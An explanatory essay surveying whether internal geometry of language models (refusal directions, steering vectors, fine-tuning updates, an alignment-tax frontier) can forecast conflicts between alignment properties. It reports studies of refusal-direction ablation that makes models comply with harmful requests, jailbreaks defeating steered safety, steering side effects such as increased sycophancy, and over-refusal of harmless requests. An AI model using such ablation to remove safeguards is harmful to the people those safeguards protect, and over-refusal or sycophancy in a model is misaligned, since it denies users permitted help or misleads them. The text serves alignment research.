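# Can representation geometry predict which alignment properties will conflict?

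## Directions, subspaces and fine-tuning updates inside a language model

Representation geometry is the study of how a neural network arranges its internal vectors, including which ones point the same way, which are at right angles, and how much of a space two groups of them share. It may help with AI safety, where developers want a language model to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth, avoid flattering its users and still be helpful. These are alignment properties, meaning behaviours that developers want and can score. Strengthening one sometimes weakens another, and developers usually find out by changing the model and running every test again. If angles and overlaps inside the model predicted these conflicts beforehand, developers could learn of them before anyone used the model.

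### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, here just a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. If $x$ is a token's vector at the start of a layer, the layer does two additions:

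$$\tilde{x} = x + \text{Attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x})$$

The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. It has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

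No single one of these numbers has to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, which is a good reason to measure those instead of individual coordinates. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that with word embeddings (the vectors at the model's input), one can apply any invertible linear map and undo it in the next set of weights. Such a map can change angles by stretching some directions more than others, so the angle between two activation vectors depends partly on how each direction is scaled.

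### From contrasting prompts to a direction

Difference-in-means is the standard method for finding the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers run the model on a set of each, record the activations at one layer and one token position, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose each activation has three numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 2), which average to (3, 2, 2). Two harmless prompts give (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 3), which average to (1, 1, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (2, 1, 0). The third number varied among the harmless prompts, but it averages 2 in both groups, so its difference is 0.

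The researcher can now use the vector as a steering vector by adding it to activations while the model runs. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) writes the operation as $\tilde{h} = h + m v$, where $h$ is the activation, $v$ the steering vector and $m$ a multiplier that sets the strength. With $m = 1$, the harmless activation (1, 0, 3) becomes (3, 1, 3), which is closer to the harmful average. A negative $m$ moves the activation in the opposite direction. For traits such as sycophancy, Li and colleagues build $v$ from multiple-choice questions. They run each question twice and change only the answer letter, so that little besides the trait differs between the two runs.

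One can also delete a direction by directional ablation, which subtracts from each activation its component along that direction. Ablating (2, 1, 0) from (4, 1, 2) gives (0.4, −0.8, 2), which is at right angles to (2, 1, 0).

In the best-known use of these methods, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at several token positions just after the instruction. This gave many candidate vectors per model. The refusal direction is the candidate that worked best on held-out prompts, where it had to stop refusals when ablated and cause them when added, while changing little else.

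Adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for the health benefits of yoga, refused and said that yoga can be dangerous. Ablating the direction made models comply with harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the weights can make the ablation permanent. After that edit, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests a model complies with under a given test) for Qwen 7B was 79.2%, compared with 7.0% when the unedited model was asked directly. For Llama-2 7B, the rate after the edit was 22.6% with its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and 79.9% without it.

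This is strong evidence that the direction causally affects refusal, but weaker evidence that the vector contains only refusal. The harmful prompts came from collections written to test safety and the harmless ones from a general instruction dataset, so the two sets could also differ in style and topic, and subtracting their averages keeps every consistent difference. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that with a finite set of contrasting prompts, other factors that co-occur with the target can contaminate the extracted direction.

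Researchers also differ in what they subtract. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the recipe on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse. This split differs from harmful versus harmless whenever the model refuses a harmless prompt or fails to refuse a harmful one. Li and colleagues call their version a "tractable proxy", which seems the right way to treat it, especially since *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) both report that refusal involves more than one direction.

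### Why directions should mean anything

Behind the recipe stands the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents concepts (or "features") as directions in activation space. In the version that *Toy Models of Superposition* made popular, each feature has a direction $W_i$, and an activation is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

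$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

If that holds, adding a multiple of $W_1$ turns up the first feature and steering makes sense.

How far the linear representation hypothesis holds is less settled than the amount of work built on it suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, and finding one linear feature in one model is little evidence about other features or models. Small changes in how a feature is defined can also greatly affect whether it appears linear. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear readouts were 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but reached 99% at telling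 "my" pieces from "yours". The weak form is enough for forecasting conflicts if it covers the properties in question. The evidence that it does is encouraging, since the survey lists refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness among the features that experiments found to be linear in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B.

Even if each alignment property has a direction, those directions may not be orthogonal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats orthogonality as a further and stronger assumption, under which changing one feature leaves the rest untouched, and adds that it is rarely perfect. This is because a space with $n$ dimensions holds at most $n$ mutually orthogonal directions. Language models seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

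Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed superposition in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of about 0.31, so when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too, an effect called interference.

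Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Interference is also less frequent when features are rarely active. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026), which traces side effects of fine-tuning to interference, notes that two such features are active together far more rarely than either is alone. If each is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, both are active on one input in ten thousand. A steering vector added at every token removes this protection, because it is active on every input and so constantly disturbs whatever it overlaps with.

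*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that models encode relations between concepts in how closely their directions align. Two alignment properties might therefore have similar directions because the model treats them as related or because it ran out of room to separate them. Which reason applies cannot be determined from the angle alone.

The angle between two feature directions is also not enough to tell whether the features interfere. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the direction along which a model writes a feature from the direction along which something later reads it. Suppose two features are written along (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their cosine is 0.71, which suggests heavy overlap. But if later layers read the first feature by taking the dot product with (1, −1) and the second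 with (0, 1), each reading picks up only its own feature. Clean readout requires the dot product of each feature's reading direction with the other's writing direction to be near zero. Steering vectors are writing directions, so comparing two of them leaves out how the rest of the model reads them, and I doubt any measure built only on steering vectors can fully make up for that.

### Fine-tuning updates and their main directions

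Steering does not change a model's weights. Developers more often change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. The natural thing to study then is the fine-tuning update, which is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. For instance, in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) subtract a base model's weights from those of the same model after safety training, and do the same for training on mathematics or on harmful answers. Each update consists of one matrix of changes, $\Delta W$, for each weight matrix in the model.

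These matrices are large. A square one in GPT-3, whose activations have 12,288 numbers, has about 151 million entries. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper, freezes the original weights $W_0$ and learns only a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. At rank 4, the same matrix needs about 98,000 trained numbers. In a rank-1 example, $B$ is the column (2, 1) and $A$ is the row (1, 1). The update adds the two numbers in its input and multiplies (2, 1) by the sum. An input of (1, 1) produces (4, 2), and an input of (1, −1) produces (0, 0).

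Experiments show, surprisingly, that such a low-rank update can be enough. When Hu and colleagues adapted two types of attention matrix in GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries, rank 1 gave 73.4% accuracy and rank 64 gave 73.5%. They did not expect small ranks to work for every task, and gave learning a new language as a likely exception. For reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, Thinking Machines' *LoRA primer* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning even at small ranks.

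A full fine-tuning update comes without any such factors, but one can find its main directions afterwards with a singular value decomposition (SVD). This rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece reads its input along a unit vector $v_i$, multiplies by a number $\sigma_i$ (the singular value), and writes along a unit vector $u_i$. The $v_i$ are at right angles to each other, as are the $u_i$, and the pieces are ordered from largest $\sigma_i$ to smallest. The SVD of the toy update above has a single piece with $\sigma_1 \approx 3.16$, which reads along (0.71, 0.71) and writes along (0.89, 0.45). For a real update, one keeps the first $k$ singular vectors on one side, either the $v_i$ or the $u_i$. All the vectors that can be made by adding multiples of these form a subspace, which is a line if $k$ is 1,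 a plane if $k$ is 2, and so on.

If $k$, the number of directions kept from an update, is large, the resulting subspace may be largely noise. Hu and colleagues trained the same model at rank 8 and at rank 64 and found that the two updates overlapped substantially in their top direction but not in the others, which they suspected were mostly noise from training. The directions also depend on the training method. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA tends to add prominent new singular vectors to the weight matrices, nearly orthogonal to all the original ones, whereas full fine-tuning almost never does, even when both reach the same accuracy on the task. Comparing an update made with LoRA to one made without it may therefore measure the method as much as the behaviour.

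### Gradients

A fine-tuning update is the sum of many small steps. Each step is meant to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model is doing on some objective. The step moves the weights in the direction opposite to the loss's gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Two objectives give two gradients, $g_1$ and $g_2$. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call these gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. A small step $-t\,g_1$ then increases the second loss, because it changes that loss by about $-t\,(g_1 \cdot g_2)$ and the dot product is negative.

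Joint training can lower both losses even when their gradients conflict. For example, the gradients $g_1 = (2, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 2)$ conflict because their dot product is −2. A step of 0.1 against $g_1$ alone raises the second loss by 0.2, but a step of 0.1 against the sum of the gradients, (1, 2), lowers the first loss by 0.2 and the second by 0.3. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict is harmful mainly when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply.

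### What each measure compares

Cosine similarity compares two vectors, such as two steering vectors, a steering vector and the refusal direction, or two gradients. Subspace overlap compares two subspaces, usually those spanned by the top singular vectors of two fine-tuning updates, so it can be computed from the weights alone. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations, such as those of two fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and doesn't require extracting a direction first.

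## What it means for two alignment properties to conflict, and what a forecast must do

Two alignment properties conflict when strengthening one measurably weakens the other. Coupling is broader and covers any case where changing one property strengthens or weakens another.

Under both definitions, whether two properties conflict can depend on which one is being strengthened. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards dozens of behaviours and scored the effects on 67 behaviours. In 18–26% of the pairs where steering towards each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

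### Three kinds of conflict

The answer also depends on how developers strengthen a property.

Steering causes a side effect when a vector added to change one property also changes another property. Researchers compare the same model with and without the vector, and removing the vector reverses the side effect.

Later fine-tuning does damage when training a model for something else weakens a property it already has. The comparison is between the model before and after this training. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can make a model less safe, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer, can make it more sycophantic.

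Joint training produces a trade-off when developers train a model for two properties at once and it ends up with less of one than a specialist, a second model trained for that property alone. A property can improve throughout joint training and still end up well below the specialist's level.

Two properties can conflict in one of these senses but not in another. In the previous section's example of conflicting gradients, a step for one objective alone harmed the other, which is how later fine-tuning does damage. But a step for both objectives together helped both, so joint training did not have this problem, at least at that point.

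Something similar happens in real models. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Accuracy started at about 2%, and training for clarity alone raised it to 13%. Training for accuracy alone raised it to 54%, but training for all three raised it only to 36%. That gap may be due to conciseness rather than clarity, since training for conciseness alone reduced accuracy to zero.

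Even for one kind of conflict, the result can depend on the test. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied steering against over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. One of their methods first makes the steering vector orthogonal to a direction for genuine refusal. On Qwen-7B, this method raised compliance with such harmless requests by 7 percentage points and raised the safety score on plainly harmful requests from 88% to 93%. But when they put a jailbreak (text written to get around refusals) in front of the same harmful requests, steering lowered the safety score from 60% to 48%. Under jailbreaks, steering lowered the safety score in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. A forecast therefore has to name the test as well as the two properties.

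### Measuring the side effects of steering

*SteeringSafety* is a benchmark of 18 datasets in nine areas: refusal, explicit bias, implicit bias, two types of hallucination, social behaviours (including sycophancy), reasoning, honesty and factuality, and moral and political judgment. Siu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods. Three build the steering vector by difference-in-means, and the other two use the direction along which the activations, or differences between them, vary most. Each intervention aimed to remove refusal or to reduce one type of hallucination or bias, and Siu and colleagues then scored the steered model on the other areas as well as the targeted one.

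They summarise the side effects of an intervention in one number, which they call entanglement. If $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y_d'$ its score afterwards, then over the $n$ datasets outside the target area

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}(y_d' - y_d)^2}$$

Squaring the changes in score removes their signs. If steering raises one score by 10 points, lowers another by 10 and leaves two unchanged, entanglement is about 7 points. It would be the same if both scores had risen by 10 or both had fallen by 10. Entanglement therefore measures coupling, and finding conflicts requires looking at the individual scores.

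Social behaviours and moral and political judgment changed most. Their average entanglement was over 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models, while reasoning stayed under 2%. In the most extreme cases, scores for social behaviours fell by 76%, removing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral questions by 26%, and steering against hallucination moved political views from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, depending on the model.

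Some of these effects are not conflicts. When Siu and colleagues removed refusal, models became more sycophantic, so two desirable properties got worse together. If the effect also runs in reverse, strengthening refusal would reduce sycophancy. They did not test this because adding the refusal direction tends to make models refuse everything, and the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. The political shifts are hard to classify because developers don't agree on which direction is an improvement.

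The clearer conflicts came from interventions meant to improve the model. When Llama was steered to stop contradicting the text it was given, it became partly jailbroken, much more explicitly biased and worse at moral questions. This happened even when the steering vector was active only on prompts resembling the target ones. In Qwen, reducing implicit bias could increase explicit bias.

The size of a side effect also depends on how strongly one steers. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any vector that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also cut answers off at 64 tokens, so they would miss harm that appears later.

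A better score on the target property can also be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The aggregate score did not show this difference. If steering never strengthened the intended property, its side effects are weak evidence about whether that property conflicts with others.

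### Helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied joint training in the reward model, the component of RLHF that scores answers to provide the reward for later training. A reward model is trained on pairs of answers to give the answer people preferred a higher score. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models from six small language models on comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness, or both, with three random seeds for each combination.

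The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each type of reward model preferred the better answer, averaged over the base models.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (AlpacaEval Easy) | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| Refusing offensive requests | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Answering safe requests that sound unsafe | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |

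Training on both objectives did not reduce performance on general instructions and reduced it fairly little on offensive requests. On dangerous requests, the jointly trained model was less than half as accurate as the harmlessness specialist. The size of the trade-off varies so much with the type of request that "helpfulness against harmlessness" is too coarse a pair to forecast.

Tanwar and Atanasova also calculate retention, which is the share of cases answered correctly by at least one specialist that the jointly trained model also answered correctly. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests, which they read as a sign of interference. But retention would be 0.5 if all three models guessed at random between two answers. A low value on a difficult test may therefore mean only that none of the models had learned the task, so the table is better evidence of interference.

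They then identified the neurons (individual units within a layer) associated with each objective by choosing the 10% with the highest average activation on that objective's data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Random sets matched to these in neurons per layer overlapped by 30%.

Switching off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness specialist lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Switching off the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness specialist lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons suppresses the opposite objective, but weakened preferences are a simpler explanation for much of this. The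 helpfulness specialist preferred the refusal in only 0.2% of the pairs about dangerous requests, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so anything that weakens its preferences will move that figure up towards 50%. Switching off the neurons did push the models' scores towards zero.

Their patching experiment doesn't have this problem. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from each specialist into the jointly trained model and checked whether the two patches changed its accuracy in the same direction (scored +1) or in opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tests the average score was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. This suggests that the two objectives use the same neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tests the effect nearly disappeared, with an average of −0.04 compared with +0.09 for random neurons.

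The result is encouraging for geometric forecasts because it connects shared neurons with a trade-off in behaviour. But it is not a forecast, since Tanwar and Atanasova found the shared neurons after training. They also studied only one pair of objectives. Without a compatible pair for comparison, an overlap of 50% could be typical of any two objectives.

### A predictor that needs no geometry

Lu and Jiang derive a rule for joint training that uses only a model's responses and their rewards. Suppose the model gives response $y$ to a prompt with probability $p(y)$. Each response earns a reward $r_m(y)$ on every objective $m$, and training combines these rewards into one score $s(y)$, usually a weighted sum.

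A training step should raise the average score without changing the model too much at once. If it maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the current probabilities, the best step multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta s(y)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales them to sum to 1. When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s(y)}$ is close to $1 + \eta s(y)$, and rescaling divides by about $1 + \eta \bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. So

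$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \approx p(y)\,[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})]$$

Responses with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. Multiplying by $r_m(y)$, summing over all responses and subtracting the old average gives the change in objective $m$:

$$\Delta \bar{r}_m \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\, r_m(y)\,(s(y) - \bar{s}) = \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

With many prompts, we average the covariance over them. An objective improves if the responses that do well on it also tend to get high overall scores, and gets worse if they tend to get low ones.

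For example, suppose a model gives a long correct answer half the time and a short wrong answer the other half. The long answer gets 1 for accuracy and 0 for conciseness, and the short one gets the reverse. With weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on conciseness, the long answer scores 0.4 overall and the short one scores 0.6. The covariance between accuracy and the overall score is −0.05, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers accuracy from 50% to 49.5%. Swapping the weights makes the covariance +0.05, and accuracy rises.

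For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one part per objective:

$$\text{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j \lambda_j\,\text{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the weight on objective $j$. The $j = m$ term is the objective's own variance times its weight, which is never negative. An objective therefore declines only when others that are negatively correlated with it outweigh this term. Lu and Jiang show that a similar rule holds for common training methods that clip large updates, as long as clipping removes little of the gradient. In that rule, the weight that the update gives each response replaces $s$.

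In their experiments, the covariance predicted some declines and missed others. When they trained a model to follow formatting constraints while staying helpful and concise, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts, far more than for the other objectives. Helpfulness fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while constraint following rose by 0.19. But the average covariance for helpfulness was slightly positive, so its sign alone would have predicted a small improvement. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell from a peak of 50% to 36% although hardly any prompts had a negative covariance. In a summarisation task, coverage of the source text fell from 0.24 to 0.05 with negative covariance on only 2% of prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the rule describing one small step, while training takes many steps and the covariance changes as it proceeds.

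The rule is still a useful baseline for judging geometry. It requires sampling responses from the original model, scoring them on both properties and computing the covariance, all without examining activations or weights. If the angle between two steering vectors predicts a conflict no better than the rule does, there is little reason to extract the vectors.

### What a forecast must do

Measuring every side effect of steering takes a lot of computation. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 generated answers per model to measure how steering each behaviour changes the others, and a second language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the effects they tested were significant, so checking only a few properties would miss many of them. A forecast is useful if it replaces most of this work.

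A forecast can use only what is available before the intervention. Lu and Jiang averaged their covariances over the whole training run. That works for explaining a decline, but a forecast would have to use the values at the start. Similarly, two fine-tuning updates exist only after two rounds of training, so their overlap can at best forecast what happens when developers combine the updates or train for both objectives together.

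A forecast should give the sign of an effect as well as its size. Size alone would show that two properties are coupled but not whether the coupling helps. Sign and size also seem to depend on different things. Some behaviours move easily whichever behaviour is steered. In Ong and colleagues' data, the choice of measured behaviour explained 34–49% of the variation in effect size, while the choice of steered behaviour explained 5–15%.

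This makes the choice of baseline important. Ong and colleagues built a forecaster from unsteered text, and for each steered behaviour it listed the five others it expected to change most. Between 25% and 34% of those were among the most strongly affected tenth. Ranking behaviours by how much they had moved under other steering vectors did better, at 42–54%, though it requires having steered the model many times already. The forecaster did beat a simple baseline at predicting the sign of a change. It was right for 68–78% of the effects it predicted to be largest, while always guessing the more common sign was right for 50–58%. Without that baseline, accuracy on sign can mislead, because if 80% of effects in a dataset were positive, a forecaster with 75% accuracy would do worse than always guessing positive. Li and colleagues found that a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicts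 how far it shifts attack success rates, and *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy (2026)* cites this as a reason to audit steering vectors. That finding needs the same kind of comparison with a baseline.

Finally, a forecast has to work on properties and models it was not fitted to. Lu and Jiang's mathematics experiments show why testing on new models matters. With the same objectives and training procedure, most methods sacrificed accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, while eight of ten improved all three objectives on Qwen3-1.7B. A fixed list of conflicting pairs would be wrong for one of these models, so the forecast must use something that differs between them.

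Testing a forecast on new properties is hard because pairs of properties are not independent. Ten properties give 45 pairs, but each property appears in nine of them. If the steering vector for honesty is poor, or the honesty test is noisy, all nine pairs involving honesty are affected. Holding out random pairs doesn't solve this, because both properties in a held-out pair still appear in the pairs used for fitting. Ong and colleagues instead hold out a behaviour entirely when they test a predictor on it.

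The number of independent observations can decide whether a result counts as evidence. A correlation of about 0.3 passes the usual 5% significance test with 45 independent observations, but with ten it must reach about 0.63. No simple formula gives the true number for such a study, but 45 is too high. Shuffling the names of the properties gives a fairer test than shuffling the 45 values separately, because it keeps each property's nine pairs together.

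The properties may also overlap. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, in which answers become either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variance in their measured effects. After adjusting for how easily each behaviour moves, they estimate that the effects have only about five independent dimensions, compared with 23–26 when they shuffled the data. A measure that detected only whether steering makes answers longer could therefore appear to predict hundreds of different side effects. Safety behaviours depended much less on this pattern in the two Gemma models than in Qwen, so such a measure could do well overall and still miss the conflicts that matter most.

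## The theory that the angle between two directions sets the trade-off

The alignment tax is the capability that a model loses when developers make it safer. Developers usually measure it by comparing benchmark scores before and after safety training. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) instead derives it from angles between directions inside the model, which researchers could measure before training. The same formulas would apply to two alignment properties, because the mathematics is not specific to safety and capability.

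### The premises

Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the activations at some layer, that training shifts those activations by a limited amount, and that the gain in safety or a capability is the dot product of its direction with the shift.

Let $v$ be a unit vector (a vector of length 1) for safety. For a capability, such as accuracy on mathematics problems, Young takes the gradient of its score with respect to the activation and rescales it to length 1. The result, $c$, is the direction in which a small shift raises the score fastest. If training shifts the activation by $\delta$, the changes in safety and capability are

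$$\Delta_S = v \cdot \delta, \qquad \Delta_C = c \cdot \delta, \qquad \text{with } \|\delta\| \le B$$

The budget $B$ stands in for a penalty that RLHF usually includes to keep the model close to its original output probabilities. For small shifts, the penalty is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly a small shift in each direction alters the outputs. Young replaces $F$ with its average, which treats shifts of the same size as altering the outputs equally in every direction. The formulas still hold without this simplification, but the angles in them are different.

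Rescaling the gradient to unit length discards the steepness of the score, which matters when comparing capabilities. Suppose two capabilities have cosines of −0.2 and −0.6 with the safety direction $v$, and their gradients have lengths 10 and 1. A shift of length 1 along $v$ then lowers the first score by 2 points and the second by 0.6, although judging by the angles alone, the second would fall more.

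It is also unclear how to measure the directions. The formulas need the directions in which the scores rise, and the methods Young proposes may not find them. Young proposes finding $v$ with a difference-in-means vector, the way Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction, and $c$ with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. But a difference-in-means vector describes how activations differ between two sets of prompts, and a probe can detect that a prompt is about mathematics without identifying a direction that improves the model's mathematics.

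Training changes weights, so it shifts the activations for different inputs by different amounts. Young's $\delta$ is the average of these shifts, which suits average benchmark scores but, as Young acknowledges, not attacks designed to find the worst case. Describing Goyal and Daumé's steering method would require two values of $\Delta_S$, because the method raised safety on plainly harmful requests and lowered it under jailbreaks.

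Dot products capture only effects proportional to the shift. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derive and observe a loss of helpfulness that grows with the square of the steering strength, even when the steering vector has no systematic relation to the correct answers.

### The frontier

The frontier is the largest safety gain that training can achieve for each change in capability. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between $v$ and $c$, and let $u$ be the unit vector at right angles to $c$ in the plane containing both. Then

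$$v = \cos\alpha\; c + \sin\alpha\; u$$

Any shift consists of an amount $\Delta_C$ along $c$, some amount $y$ along $u$, and a remainder at right angles to both, which changes neither score. The safety gain is therefore

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + y \sin\alpha$$

The budget requires $\Delta_C^2 + y^2 \le B^2$, so $y$ can be at most $\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$. Substituting this gives Young's frontier:

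$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

If $B = 1$ and the cosine is 0.3, then $\sin\alpha \approx 0.954$. If training must leave the capability unchanged, safety can rise by up to 0.954. If training maximizes only safety, it shifts activations along $v$, which raises safety by the full 1 and also raises the capability by 0.3. The two compete only when training raises the capability by more than 0.3. For example, raising it by 0.8 limits the safety gain to 0.81.

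With a cosine of −0.3, pursuing safety alone lowers the capability by 0.3. Leaving the capability unchanged again permits a safety gain of 0.954, but this time avoiding a capability loss requires giving up the other 0.046 of safety. With the positive cosine, nobody would choose to leave the capability unchanged, because a different shift improves both scores.

Young proves that for each point on the curve, there is a shift that reaches it. Real training may not find that shift, and it may use part of its budget on changes that help neither score, in which case it ends up below the curve. The curve describes the best possible training, so it can't by itself predict the outcome of a particular run.

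### The tax rate

Young summarises the geometry in a single number, the alignment tax rate. With one capability it is the squared cosine, $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$. With several, it is the squared length of the projection of $v$ onto the capability subspace, which contains every combination of the capability directions:

$$\tau = \|P_C v\|^2$$

The part of $v$ outside that subspace has length $\sqrt{1-\tau}$, so the largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. A cosine of 0.3 gives a tax rate of 0.09 and a gain of $\sqrt{0.91} \approx 0.954$, as before. A small cosine reduces the gain only slightly because the tax rate is the square of the cosine.

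If the capability directions are at right angles, their separate tax rates add up. Cosines of 0.3 and −0.4 give $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$, which leaves 0.866 of the safety gain. If the directions are not at right angles, the sum can be wrong. Young points out that the joint rate can be lower than the sum, as when two capabilities have the same direction and the sum counts that direction twice.

The joint rate can also be much higher. Let the capability directions be (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), and the safety direction (0, 1). The separate tax rates are 0 and about 0.08, but the joint rate is 1. Although the two capabilities are very similar, keeping both exactly fixed also fixes the difference between them, which here lies nearly along the safety direction. Protecting a long list of related capabilities could therefore lead to a much higher tax than any single angle suggests.

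### Squaring removes the sign

A tax rate of 0.81 can come from a cosine of +0.9 or −0.9. The table shows how different these cases are when $B = 1$.

| Cosine | Tax rate | Capability change if training pursues only safety | Best safety gain with capability fixed | Best safety gain if capability may rise but not fall | Best equal gain in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 0.81 | +0.9 | 0.436 | 1 | 0.975 |
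| +0.3 | 0.09 | +0.3 | 0.954 | 1 | 0.806 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.707 |
| −0.3 | 0.09 | −0.3 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.592 |
| −0.9 | 0.81 | −0.9 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.224 |

Improving either score greatly improves the other at +0.9 and greatly worsens it at −0.9. The tax rate correctly gives the safety gain available when the capability is held fixed, but developers rarely object if a capability improves.

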